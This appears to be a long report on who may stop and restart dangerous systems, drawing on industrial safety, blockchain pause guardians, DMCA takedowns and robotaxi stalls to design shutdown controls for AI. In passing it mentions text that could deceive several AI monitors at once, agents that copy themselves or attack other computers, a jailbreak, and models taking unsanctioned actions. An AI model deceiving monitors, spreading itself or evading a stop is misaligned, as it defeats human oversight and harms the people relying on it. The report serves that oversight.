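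Another option is to keep a bypass key in a safe, sealed in a tamper-evident bag like those the DNSSEC operator uses for its signing devices, so that anyone who uses the key leaves a trace. An auditor should count how often staff have used the bypass, because if they use it every week, they are routinely acting without the quorum.

### Two-out-of-three voting

Industrial shutdown systems have long used a quorum of instruments. A chemical reactor might have three pressure sensors, and the controller stops the process when at least two report dangerous pressure. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. It lets the plant tolerate one sensor that wrongly reports danger and one that fails to report it, and staff can often repair a faulty sensor without shutting the plant down.

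Three monitors are better than two, as we can see using the monitor from the false-alarm example. It missed 1% of emergencies and had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day.

| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 2.7 years |
| Two monitors, both must agree | 2% | 2,700 years |
| Three monitors, two must agree | 0.03% | 900 years |

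Requiring two of three monitors to agree improves on a single monitor in both respects, and the same is true of people. With the earlier probabilities, a single holder can issue a needed stop 90% of the time and has a 2% chance of being compromised. If two of three holders must approve, they can issue a needed stop 97% of the time, and the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 0.12%.

The comparison has limits. Sensors respond within a fraction of a second, so a plant can take votes continuously, while a quorum of people must first be called and then persuaded. Voting also relies on independent errors. If one in ten of the monitors' misses comes from a cause that affects all three, the system misses about 0.12% of emergencies instead of 0.03%. Three AI monitors built on the same language model may share far more of their errors than that, and a text that deceives one could well deceive the others.

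Voting protects even less against an intruder who can reprogram the voters. At the Saudi refinery, a mismatch between redundant processors shut the process down, which eventually led to the intruders being discovered. Malicious software that produced the same wrong answer on every processor might have passed the check. An operator who uses several monitors or approval servers should therefore ensure that no single administrator account can change enough of them to determine the result.

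## Letting anyone stop and only a few restart

Requiring several people to approve a stop makes sense when a wrongful stop does serious harm. When a needless stop does little harm but a missed one does a lot, it is better to let one person stop the system and require several approvals to restart it. Stopping a harmless machine wastes only a little time, since a colleague can restart it, whereas restarting a dangerous machine may do harm that nobody can undo.

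### Stops on the factory floor

Every worker at Toyota may stop the production line over a threat to quality by pulling a cord, according to Toyota UK's *Andon*. A Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that the pull lights a lamp and the line keeps running to a fixed position, the end of one complete job, while a supervisor hurries over. This takes perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog. In most cases, the supervisor and the worker fix the problem in time, and the supervisor pulls the cord again so that the line never stops.

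The worker doesn't need anyone's approval, because the line stops unless the supervisor cancels the pull. The supervisor can therefore catch a false alarm, and the line will still stop for a real one if the supervisor is absent. The delay before the line stops is acceptable when the problem is a badly fitted part, but it would be far too long for someone whose sleeve has caught in a machine, so machines also have emergency-stop buttons.

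ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stop buttons (ISO 13850), focuses on making the restart deliberate. Releasing the button must be intentional, and it may only allow a restart, not cause one. The instructions must also tell the operator to inspect the machine before resetting it. *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, adds that a person must reset the stop at the same button that triggered it. Nobody can clear it from a distant control centre, so someone has to go to the machine, where they can see whether a colleague is still inside.

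US lockout rules reserve the restart for particular people, while ISO 13850 doesn't restrict who can reset a machine. A worker who repairs a machine first cuts its power and puts a padlock on the switch. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, normally requires the same worker to remove the lock. If six people each fit a lock, the power stays off until all six have finished. This gives control of the restart to the people an early restart would injure.

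An exception covers workers who have gone home, because one absent person could otherwise keep a whole plant shut. The employer may have someone else remove the lock under a documented procedure, after verifying that the worker is not on the site. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock has been removed before they return to work. An OSHA interpretation reproduced by J. J. Keller (2000) permits master keys only under this exception.

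### Guardians who can pause but not resume

Blockchain finance has the most explicit software version of this principle. Its lending and trading services, called protocols, are programs that hold users' money and apply fixed rules. Each program specifies who may pause it and who may resume it, and anyone can usually read the code.

In 2019, the lending protocol Compound was preparing to delay its administrators' changes by at least two days, so that users could leave before a harmful change took effect. The security company OpenZeppelin (2019) explained that the delay would also make honest administrators too slow to contain a critical bug. Compound therefore added a "pause guardian" who could act instantly. At first the guardian could also unpause. Gauntlet's *guide to protocol risk controls* describes a later arrangement in which the guardian can halt new deposits, loans, transfers and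 forced sales of borrowers' collateral, but restoring them takes a vote of token holders. The guardian can't prevent users from withdrawing their deposits, which limits the harm from a wrongful pause.

Other protocols give the power to pause and the power to restart to different key holders. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* suggests using a single key to pause, because that is fast, and a wallet that needs several signatures to unpause. Base's *pause activity* recommends separate roles so that more people can stop a token than can resume it. A buyer still has to check the code, because a role called "guardian" may have both powers. In a newer version of Compound, for example, the guardian can call a function that switches features both off and on.

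In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) verified the timing of 52 emergency interventions. Key holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes and committees in 60 to 90 minutes, while token-holder votes took days or weeks. A vote is too slow to stop a theft, and it also delays a restart.

On 4 November 2023, someone reported a critical flaw in the lending protocol Aave through its bug bounty programme, and Aave's guardian paused or froze the exposed markets the same day. According to Aave (2023), nobody had exploited the flaw and no funds were lost. The guardian also had the power to unpause the markets, but it waited for token holders to vote to approve the fixes. Most markets resumed on 12 and 13 November and the last asset on 16 November, so service was interrupted for eight to twelve days.

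During those days, borrowers in paused markets couldn't repay their loans or add collateral. If prices had moved against them, the protocol could have sold their collateral as soon as it restarted. Aave's *Authorizing Use of Grace Sentinel* (2023) proposed a grace period to prevent this, and users of one major asset got about three hours to protect their positions. A restart plan therefore has to protect the users who were locked out, as well as fix the original fault.

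### When the authority to stop expires

Some protocols let the guardian's authority lapse after a set time so that users don't have to trust a guardian forever. But Elem and Talmon report that when an attacker struck the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025, nobody could pause its older pools because their pause window had ended. Balancer's team paused a newer set of pools, whose window was still open, and contained the loss.

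Elem and Talmon recommend mandates that voters must periodically renew, but voters can forget. Compound has a separate guardian who can cancel harmful proposals before they take effect. That guardian's term expired on 17 February 2025, and Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) appeared 37 days later. The renewed term expired on 11 September, and the next proposal came three days late. In February 2026, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended the role to 2030. That avoids another lapse but gives up most of the protection that a short term was meant to provide. A better solution is to start each renewal a month or two before the old term ends.

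### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

MakerDAO, now called Sky, let a much larger group stop its protocol but charged them for it. The protocol issues Dai, a collateral-backed digital currency that tracks the dollar. Holders of another token, MKR, governed the protocol by voting. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* explains that they could also pay MKR into a shutdown module, and once the total reached a threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown. Depositors could not get their tokens back, even if the total fell short. The module was meant to be used if there was a critical bug or if a malicious majority had taken over the voting.

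The cost of triggering a shutdown had to deter people who could profit from one. An attacker could borrow MKR, sell it, shut the protocol down and buy the tokens back after their price collapsed. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis from 2022, assumed that the price would fall from $1,500 to $75 and that an attacker could borrow 110,000 MKR. The trade would make about $157 million. At a threshold of 150,000 MKR, the attacker would have to destroy tokens worth $225 million, for a net loss of $68 million. The threshold had been 100,000 MKR until that May, according to MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022). On the same assumptions, an attack at the old threshold would have made a net profit of nearly $7 million.

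The deposit deterred honest users too. According to the analysis, holders who learned of a critical bug would do better to sell their MKR than to burn it, but a government that wanted to destroy the protocol might not care about the cost. Small holders also risked losing their tokens for nothing. The voting majority could disarm the module while small holders were still collecting deposits, which was a serious flaw in a defence against a malicious majority.

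The threshold kept rising. An early guide, also called *Emergency Shutdown*, put it at 50,000 MKR. By November 2024 it was 300,000, and MakerDAO's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024) raised it to 500,000. The same vote registered several emergency stops, each limited to a single kind of action. In May 2025, MakerDAO's *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025) disabled the module by setting the threshold to infinity. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk of malicious triggering and the enormous effort of unwinding the system. The vote was also part of a move to a new token, so security may not have been the only reason.

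MakerDAO closed its original single-collateral system in May 2020, but The Block's *MakerDAO shuts down the Single-Collateral DAI system* (2020) describes the closure as a planned move to a replacement. The closure is therefore weak evidence of whether token holders would have burned their own money in a crisis.

### What a slow restart costs

Letting anyone stop a system works only if someone can restart it quickly after a false alarm. Suppose a laboratory lets all 2,000 employees stop its AI system, and each does so wrongly once in 1,000 years of service. That makes two wrongful stops a year. If each restart takes four hours, the laboratory loses eight hours a year, which it would hardly notice, but if each takes three days, it loses six days.

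Shortening the restart to four hours would save more time than letting fewer people stop the system. With a four-hour restart, the laboratory would lose eight hours a year even if all 2,000 employees could stop the system. If it instead cut that number to 200, it would lose 14.4 hours a year. The cut would also make it more likely that the system keeps running when it should be stopped. If five employees notice a danger, and the laboratory chose the 200 at random, there is a 59% chance that none of the five can stop the system. They would have to find someone who can and persuade that person in time.

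A slow restart also helps attackers. If 2,000 people can stop the system, an intruder needs only one of their accounts, and if restarting takes three days, a few seconds of access can cause a three-day outage. A disgruntled administrator who holds the only restart key can demand concessions before ending even a shutdown triggered by mistake. Requiring a quorum for the restart, rather than a single key holder, makes this harder.

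### Comparing the remedies

The table applies four changes to the laboratory with 2,000 callers and a three-day restart. It counts only wrongful stops and assumes staff recognise each one as a false alarm as soon as they review it.

| Change | Equivalent full outage per year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 hours | – |
| Only 200 people may stop the system | 14.4 hours | People who notice a danger may be unable to act |
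| Each stop halts a tenth of the system | 14.4 hours | A danger elsewhere keeps running |
| A stop expires after four hours unless someone extends it | 8 hours | A necessary stop may lapse |
| Staff must decide on a restart within four hours | 8 hours | They may decide in haste |

Limiting the scope of each stop is the easiest remedy to justify, if the caller can tell where the problem is. In Elem and Talmon's sample, interventions that targeted single accounts or features contained attacks about as well on average as those that halted a whole protocol or network. The sample is small, and too narrow a freeze can fail. After the Balancer attack, one network froze the suspected attacker's account, but the attacker still moved 78.5% of the funds by approving transfers from another address.

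If a stop expires automatically, a restart authority can't keep the system off just by withholding consent. But the system also resumes if the danger is real and nobody is available to extend the stop. The laboratory from earlier sections could allow one missed stop in 1,000. If expiry caused one in every 20 emergencies, the rate would be 50 times that limit. Expiry suits systems that users depend on and whose faults do limited damage, but not a model that might copy itself elsewhere.

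For such a model, the laboratory should set a deadline for the restart decision and keep the model stopped until someone decides. If the first group misses the deadline, restart authority should pass to a second group that doesn't answer to the same manager. The lockout rules have a similar fallback for when the worker has gone home. This limits how long one group can delay the restart, though both groups could still fail together.

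Requiring callers to give their names is easy and helps with any of these arrangements. The staff can ask a named caller what went wrong, which speeds up the restart, and can suspend an account that an intruder has used. Employees who expect blame may hesitate, so the laboratory should promise not to punish honest mistakes. Deposits suit employees poorly, because someone who sees a danger should not have to pay to report it. They make more sense where strangers can trigger the stop and may profit from it, but MakerDAO's experience suggests that a deposit high enough to deter attackers will also deter almost everyone else.

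An AI company could let any researcher pause a training run, since the run can usually continue from a saved copy. Two people from outside the team should approve the restart, because a team with a schedule to meet may be tempted to resume too early. Stopping a model that customers already use needs tighter limits. For instance, any employee might be allowed to suspend one suspicious agent, but only a duty officer could halt the whole service. Anyone auditing a system like OpenAI's Control Room should also ask who can let a stopped job continue, what they must check first and how long the restart took in the last drill.

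## Handling stop requests from outsiders

Outsiders are often the first to notice a problem. For example, the owner of a website that an AI agent is attacking may see the damage before the company running the agent does. A company that ignores outsiders will therefore miss some necessary stops. But if it always obeys them, anyone with a convincing story can stop its systems, and the company may not know whom to ask about a needless stop, as it would with an employee.

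Websites have faced this problem since 1998, when the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 of the Act lets copyright owners have material removed from a website without going to court. A takedown request usually affects a page or a video rather than a whole system, but website operators have handled billions of them, so takedowns are a long-running, large-scale test of accepting stop requests from strangers.

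### Notice and takedown

Suppose a photographer finds her picture on an online shop's page. The U.S. Copyright Office sets out the procedure in *Section 512 of Title 17*:

1. The photographer sends the company that hosts the shop a signed notice identifying the picture and the page. She states that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and declares under penalty of perjury that she owns the copyright or may act for the owner.
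2. The host removes the page "expeditiously", with no fixed deadline, and tells the shop.
3. If the shop believes this was a mistake, it can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. It must give its name, address and telephone number and agree that a US federal court may hear the case.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer. It restores the page after 10 to 14 business days, unless she reports that she has sued.

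Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement, or falsely claims that a removal was a mistake, can be liable for the damage and the legal costs.

The waiting period makes a false notice effective even when the victim responds quickly. If a competitor gets the shop's page removed on Monday 1 December and the shop objects the next day, the page will return on 16 December at the earliest, after the shop has missed much of the Christmas trade.

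A host can refuse a copyright takedown notice, but complying protects it from paying damages for its users' infringement. If it refuses and is wrong, it could owe up to $150,000 per work. Removing a legitimate page rarely costs the host anything, because the user would have to meet a high standard of proof to win damages. Even if a host thinks a notice has only a 1% chance of being valid, refusing has an expected cost of $1,500 at the maximum penalty for one work, far more than most pages earn.

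For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and senders of notices. One host described leaving material up as "betting the company", and four services said they complied with every request. AI companies would probably behave the same way if legislators made them liable for missed stops but not for wrongful ones.

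### How many requests are questionable

Urban and colleagues also examined a random sample of 1,826 requests, drawn from more than 108 million that companies had submitted to a public archive over six months in 2013. They found that 28.4% were questionable. About one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own. For example, one sender looking for a song by the artist Usher targeted the film *House of Usher*.

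The "questionable" category includes requests that did not clearly identify the work and requests targeting uses that copyright law might permit, so a questionable request is not necessarily false. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the figure does not apply to takedown notices in general, because the archive consisted mostly of notices to Google. This is correct, and Urban and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. Google also helped fund the research. However, the reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the disputed material was no longer visible, so they probably undercounted the errors.

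Nearly all the requests in that sample came from automated systems, but people also send questionable requests. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where most senders were individuals and small businesses, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of all the requests in the sample, and without hers the share was 36.8%. A single sender can therefore account for much of an operator's workload.

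The volume has since grown enormously. Google Search processed over five billion requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. It removed about 54% of the pages, took no action on roughly 3% because it spotted a problem, and preemptively blocked another 35% that were not yet in its index. TorrentFreak reports that Google usually catches mistaken requests against well-known sites, which suggests that smaller sites have less protection. Microsoft's Bing accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million removals requested in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. That figure excludes requests that failed a preliminary check. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the remaining requests were nearly all valid or Bing rarely looked closely.

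### False requests as a weapon

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, accusing them of using takedown notices to remove competing T-shirt sellers from its search results. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), they used at least 65 accounts to target more than 117,000 web addresses, and Google suspected them of targeting over half a million more. They allegedly posed as Amazon, Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, in whose name they claimed rights to a T-shirt reading "Pharmacy Technician".

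Google's statement, *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, says the false claims removed the websites of over 100,000 businesses. That is probably an exaggeration, since the complaint counts individual web addresses and one shop can have thousands. The men never responded to the suit, so no court tested the evidence at trial. Google then asked only for an end to the false notices, though its complaint had also sought damages, as TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports. The judge permanently banned the men from sending Google false notices, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). An injunction is a weak deterrent against people abroad who can open new accounts under other names.

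Extortionists can also send false notices and demand money to withdraw them. A host must close the accounts of repeat infringers to keep its legal protection, and a YouTube uploader can receive a "copyright strike" when a copyright owner has a video removed. Someone who lives off a channel may therefore pay rather than risk losing it. Others claim the advertising revenue directly. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* describes the US indictment of two men who allegedly took millions of dollars this way.

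Attackers who want an account suspended can also pay for mass-reporting, in which many accounts complain about the same target. This works best where software suspends an account after a certain number of complaints. If two people can run 65 accounts, 65 complaints about an AI agent may all come from the same two people. An operator should therefore judge the evidence in the complaints and never stop a system just because there are many of them.

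### Giving known senders priority

The hosts that Urban and colleagues interviewed said that first-time and occasional senders were the likeliest to send poor notices. Several had a person review every notice from such senders, and some checked whether the sender existed at all. YouTube goes further by restricting its more powerful tools to copyright owners it trusts. YouTube published these figures for the second half of 2023:

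| Tool | Who can use it | Requests rejected as abuse | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Approved users | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | Approved users | 0.00% | 1.5% |

In 2025, more than 6% of requests on the public form were again abusive. YouTube's reviewers may look less closely for abuse by people they trust, but uploaders also contested fewer of the removals those people requested, which suggests that trusted people do abuse the process less.

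Trusted senders can do more damage than others when they make a mistake. YouTube's Content ID system automatically compares videos with files that copyright owners supply, so one bad file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to notices from officially recognised "trusted flaggers". Platforms already did this voluntarily for some reporters, as *Article 22 Digital Services Act* explains. National regulators appoint the flaggers, who must be competent, independent of the platforms and accurate, according to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026). Flaggers must also publish annual reports, and the regulator can suspend or revoke their status.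 Platforms must decide on their notices without undue delay, as Radel-Cormann (2026) describes in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. The platform still decides whether to act on a notice.

The Act also requires a platform to tell the regulator when a trusted flagger sends a significant number of inaccurate notices, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If any sender frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn the sender and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Suspension is quicker than suing but does little against someone who changes names.

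### Forged official requests

A company may trust a request because it comes from the police. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping, police can ask a company for a customer's data without waiting for the usual legal review. Criminals exploit this by breaking into police email accounts and sending fake emergency requests. Krebs on Security, a cybersecurity news site, described the method in March 2022.

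The FBI warned in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) that criminals were increasingly advertising services for making fraudulent emergency requests. One claimed to control government email accounts from over 25 countries, and another offered lessons for $100. In some forged requests, the sender claimed that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. These criminals wanted data, but someone with access to such an email account could also ask an AI company to shut down a customer's system. The request would come from a genuine government address, so checking the address would not reveal the fraud.

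PayPal refused a forged request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, which included a case number and a legal code. The FBI does not explain how PayPal recognised the forgery, but it advises companies to look for altered signatures and logos, and to check that the legal codes fit the country making the request. If doubts remain, staff should telephone the sender and the authority, using numbers they already have or can find independently, because the criminal may answer an email sent to the hijacked account.

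### An intake procedure for AI systems

Suppose a company that provides AI models receives a report that a customer's agent is breaking into other people's computers. The company should first verify the sender through a separate channel. Known organisations, such as a national cybersecurity agency, can register contacts in advance. The company should still accept anonymous reports, because an employee who sees a danger at work may fear being identified. It can check the evidence in a report without knowing who sent it.

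An AI provider often has better evidence than a copyright host. YouTube can't tell who owns a song or whether someone has a licence, but a provider that keeps logs can check whether an agent sent the commands described in a report. It may not be able to do so if the customer has forbidden it to store them, or if the agent runs on someone else's servers. The response should depend on how much the staff can confirm:

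| Evidence | First response |
|---|---|
| A general claim that an agent is dangerous | Ask for details, but stop nothing |
| A specific and plausible account that staff can't yet check | Suspend the tool involved for four hours |
| Behaviour that staff can reproduce or find in the logs | Suspend the agent until its operator has responded |
| Serious harm that staff can see happening | Stop the agent and any copies, then investigate |

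Known senders need the same scrutiny as unknown ones, because their reports can have very large effects. In June 2026, after a business partner reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to disable two models.

The first measure should be narrow and temporary because many reports will be wrong. In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 are correct. If an initial check passes 95% of the correct reports and 5% of the others, the provider will act on 19 correct reports and 49 mistaken ones. If it stopped a whole agent for three days each time, innocent customers would lose a total of 147 days of service a year. Suspending one tool for four hours instead would leave them without that tool for a total of about eight days.

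The provider should tell the agent's operator what the report alleges, and restore the service as soon as staff find the report is wrong. Urban and colleagues recommend abolishing the DMCA's ten-day wait before material is restored, and an AI provider has no reason to copy it. Few victims of false notices dispute them by sending a counter-notice. Most hosts in the 2016 study received no more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some said users were too frightened to send one. Counter-notices also reveal the user's address to the person who complained. One host had seen allegedly abusive former husbands file copyright complaints to find out where their ex-wives lived. The provider should therefore pass messages between the two sides without disclosing personal details.

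Penalties should fall on people who lie or repeatedly send baseless reports, not on those who make an honest mistake. The DMCA's penalty is hard to apply because the victim has to prove that the sender knew the claim was false. Urban and colleagues would lower that standard and require senders to swear that the claim is accurate as well as that they have the right to make it. A provider can also penalize a sender without going to court, by removing their priority or closing their account. It should still read later reports from that sender, though perhaps less promptly, because someone who has lied before may eventually report a real danger.

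### When there is no time to check

An agent that is spreading to other machines could do serious damage before anyone reaches the sender or the operator. If the provider's staff can see the agent spreading, they should stop it immediately and hear from its operator afterwards.

Urgent reports that staff can't confirm are harder to handle. If one such report in 50 is correct, pausing does less harm on average than ignoring the report when a missed stop would be more than 49 times as harmful as a needless pause. That ratio is plausible for a one-hour pause of a single agent that might be attacking other computers. It is much less plausible for a system that assigns hospital beds or a model with millions of users, because a needless pause would do far more harm.

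Forged emergency requests succeed by making staff feel they have no time to check. A claim of urgency alone should therefore never widen or extend a stop. During the one-hour pause, one person can search the logs while another calls the sender. If neither finds anything to support the report, the agent should resume when the pause ends, and a second report with no new evidence should not pause it again.

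## Choosing what a stopped system does

A one-hour pause is a cautious response to an unconfirmed report only if the paused system does little harm. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm. This often means standing still or switching off, but a hospital ventilator that detects a fault should keep pumping air and sound an alarm, because switching off could kill the patient. If nobody chooses a safe state in advance, the system ends up in whatever condition the stop command leaves it in.

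### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Heavy parts may keep moving |
| 1 | The machine halts under power, and then the power goes off | The controls that halt it may be faulty |
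| 2 | The machine halts under power, and the power stays on | A fault could set it moving again |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. The designer chooses between them by assessing each machine's risks. If a heavy drum coasts for a minute without power but its motor can brake it in three seconds, category 1 is usually safer. A gripper that needs power to hold a heavy part would drop it under either category, so it needs a mechanical catch.

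SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, has a similar concept called a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A level 4 car must be able to reach this condition by itself, but a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over.

A car parked at the kerb clearly qualifies, but one stopped in a traffic lane may not. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. He says level 3 is arguably the right classification for a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

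### Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place

According to Fortune (2025), San Francisco's fire and transport leaders flagged dozens of reports of stopped robotaxis before the state approved the services. This was well before stopped robotaxis caused citywide disruption. A car designed to stop in uncertain situations may protect its passenger but keep a fire engine from reaching someone else.

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, moved when it should have stayed still. A human driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after certain crashes. California withdrew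 the company's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

Pulling over is normally the better choice, which is why Cruise had programmed its cars to do it. But after a collision, the car may fail to detect someone underneath it, so it should stay where it is until a person has checked.

### The San Francisco power cut

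On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but from about 5 p.m. requests came faster than usual, replies slowed, and some cars waited at the junctions.

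Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to have counted stops as cars. Some of the stops were also ordinary traffic delays. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

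A few of those cars did most of the known harm. According to SFCTA, at least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Waymo said in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars had requested help at once and each request took a minute, 70 operators would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them, even with no requests from other cities. A team that size can easily handle cars that get into difficulty one at a time, but it was least able to keep up during the power cut, which affected hundreds at once.

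Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Parking was much better than waiting at a junction. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News (*Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*) that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that the rules required one. Waymo blames a queue of requests rather than a lost connection. In either case, limiting how long a car waits for an answer before it looks for a safe place to park would help.

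The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark areas without power, so that the cars send fewer confirmation requests there. A state law also required robotaxi companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. But the fire department's Patrick Rabbitt told the city's supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car.

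ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and then paused the service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Withdrawing cars early reduces the number that can get stuck, but those still on the road need somewhere safe to stop.

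### The mass stall in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting some of the cars from behind.

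One passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his calls from the emergency button and that he had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another passenger reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Getting out works on a quiet street, but in the middle of a ring road it may be more dangerous than staying in the car.

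Police blamed a system failure. An unnamed industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) suspected that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. If so, the cars worked as designed, and the mistake was to treat a halt in a traffic lane as safe. The self-check explanation is one person's guess, and Baidu has not published a cause.

China suspended new robotaxi permits in April and began issuing them again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By early August, passengers could order Apollo Go cars again in three districts of Wuhan. Baidu has not said what it fixed, so other companies can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

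A command that stops a whole fleet should therefore make each car find a safe place to park, and the cars should be able to do this without help from a central service. The operator still needs to be able to halt a single car immediately if it is driving dangerously.

### Services that depend on an AI model

Stopping an AI model may also stop services that its provider knows nothing about. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, warns that stopping AI by denying it computing power will become harder as institutions automate more of their work, because all the legitimate uses will "also grind to a stop". He expects the costs to be enormous.

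Papernot's warning is plausible, but it is a forecast, and little public evidence measures the harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies face the greatest risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. He sells security software, so he has an interest in the problem, but his advice to keep an inventory of the models behind each important process is sound. A company can't plan for losing a model it doesn't know it uses, and its booking software may rely on one that another supplier chose.

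A second provider helps when one company loses access, but may not help if everyone does. Suppose provider A handles 60% of all requests and provider B handles 20%, with enough spare capacity to take on a quarter more. If A's models go offline, B can absorb another 5% of all requests, or one in 12 of those A handled. The backup is too small if everyone needs it at once, as with Waymo's remote operators. A hospital should therefore reserve capacity with the second provider or make sure its staff can do the essential work by hand.

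### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Stopping an AI agent can leave its work half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, and someone stops it after 4,000. If the agent deletes each old record before it has finished writing the new one, the stop may destroy a record. If it copies and checks each record before deleting the original, staff can safely stop it at any time and resume the move later.

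The machine stop categories suggest three ways to stop this agent. The operator can cut off the model immediately, let the agent finish the current record and then cut it off, or suspend its work but keep the model available so that staff can question it. Finishing the record is usually best for a routine stop, but an agent that may be trying to do harm could misuse the extra time. In that case, the operator should cut off its access at once and let separate, simpler software tidy up the database.

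The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, following several incidents in which models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the NCSC says organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. For the immediate stop, the NCSC recommends cutting the links between agents and their models, and it adds that organisations may also need to restrict network access.

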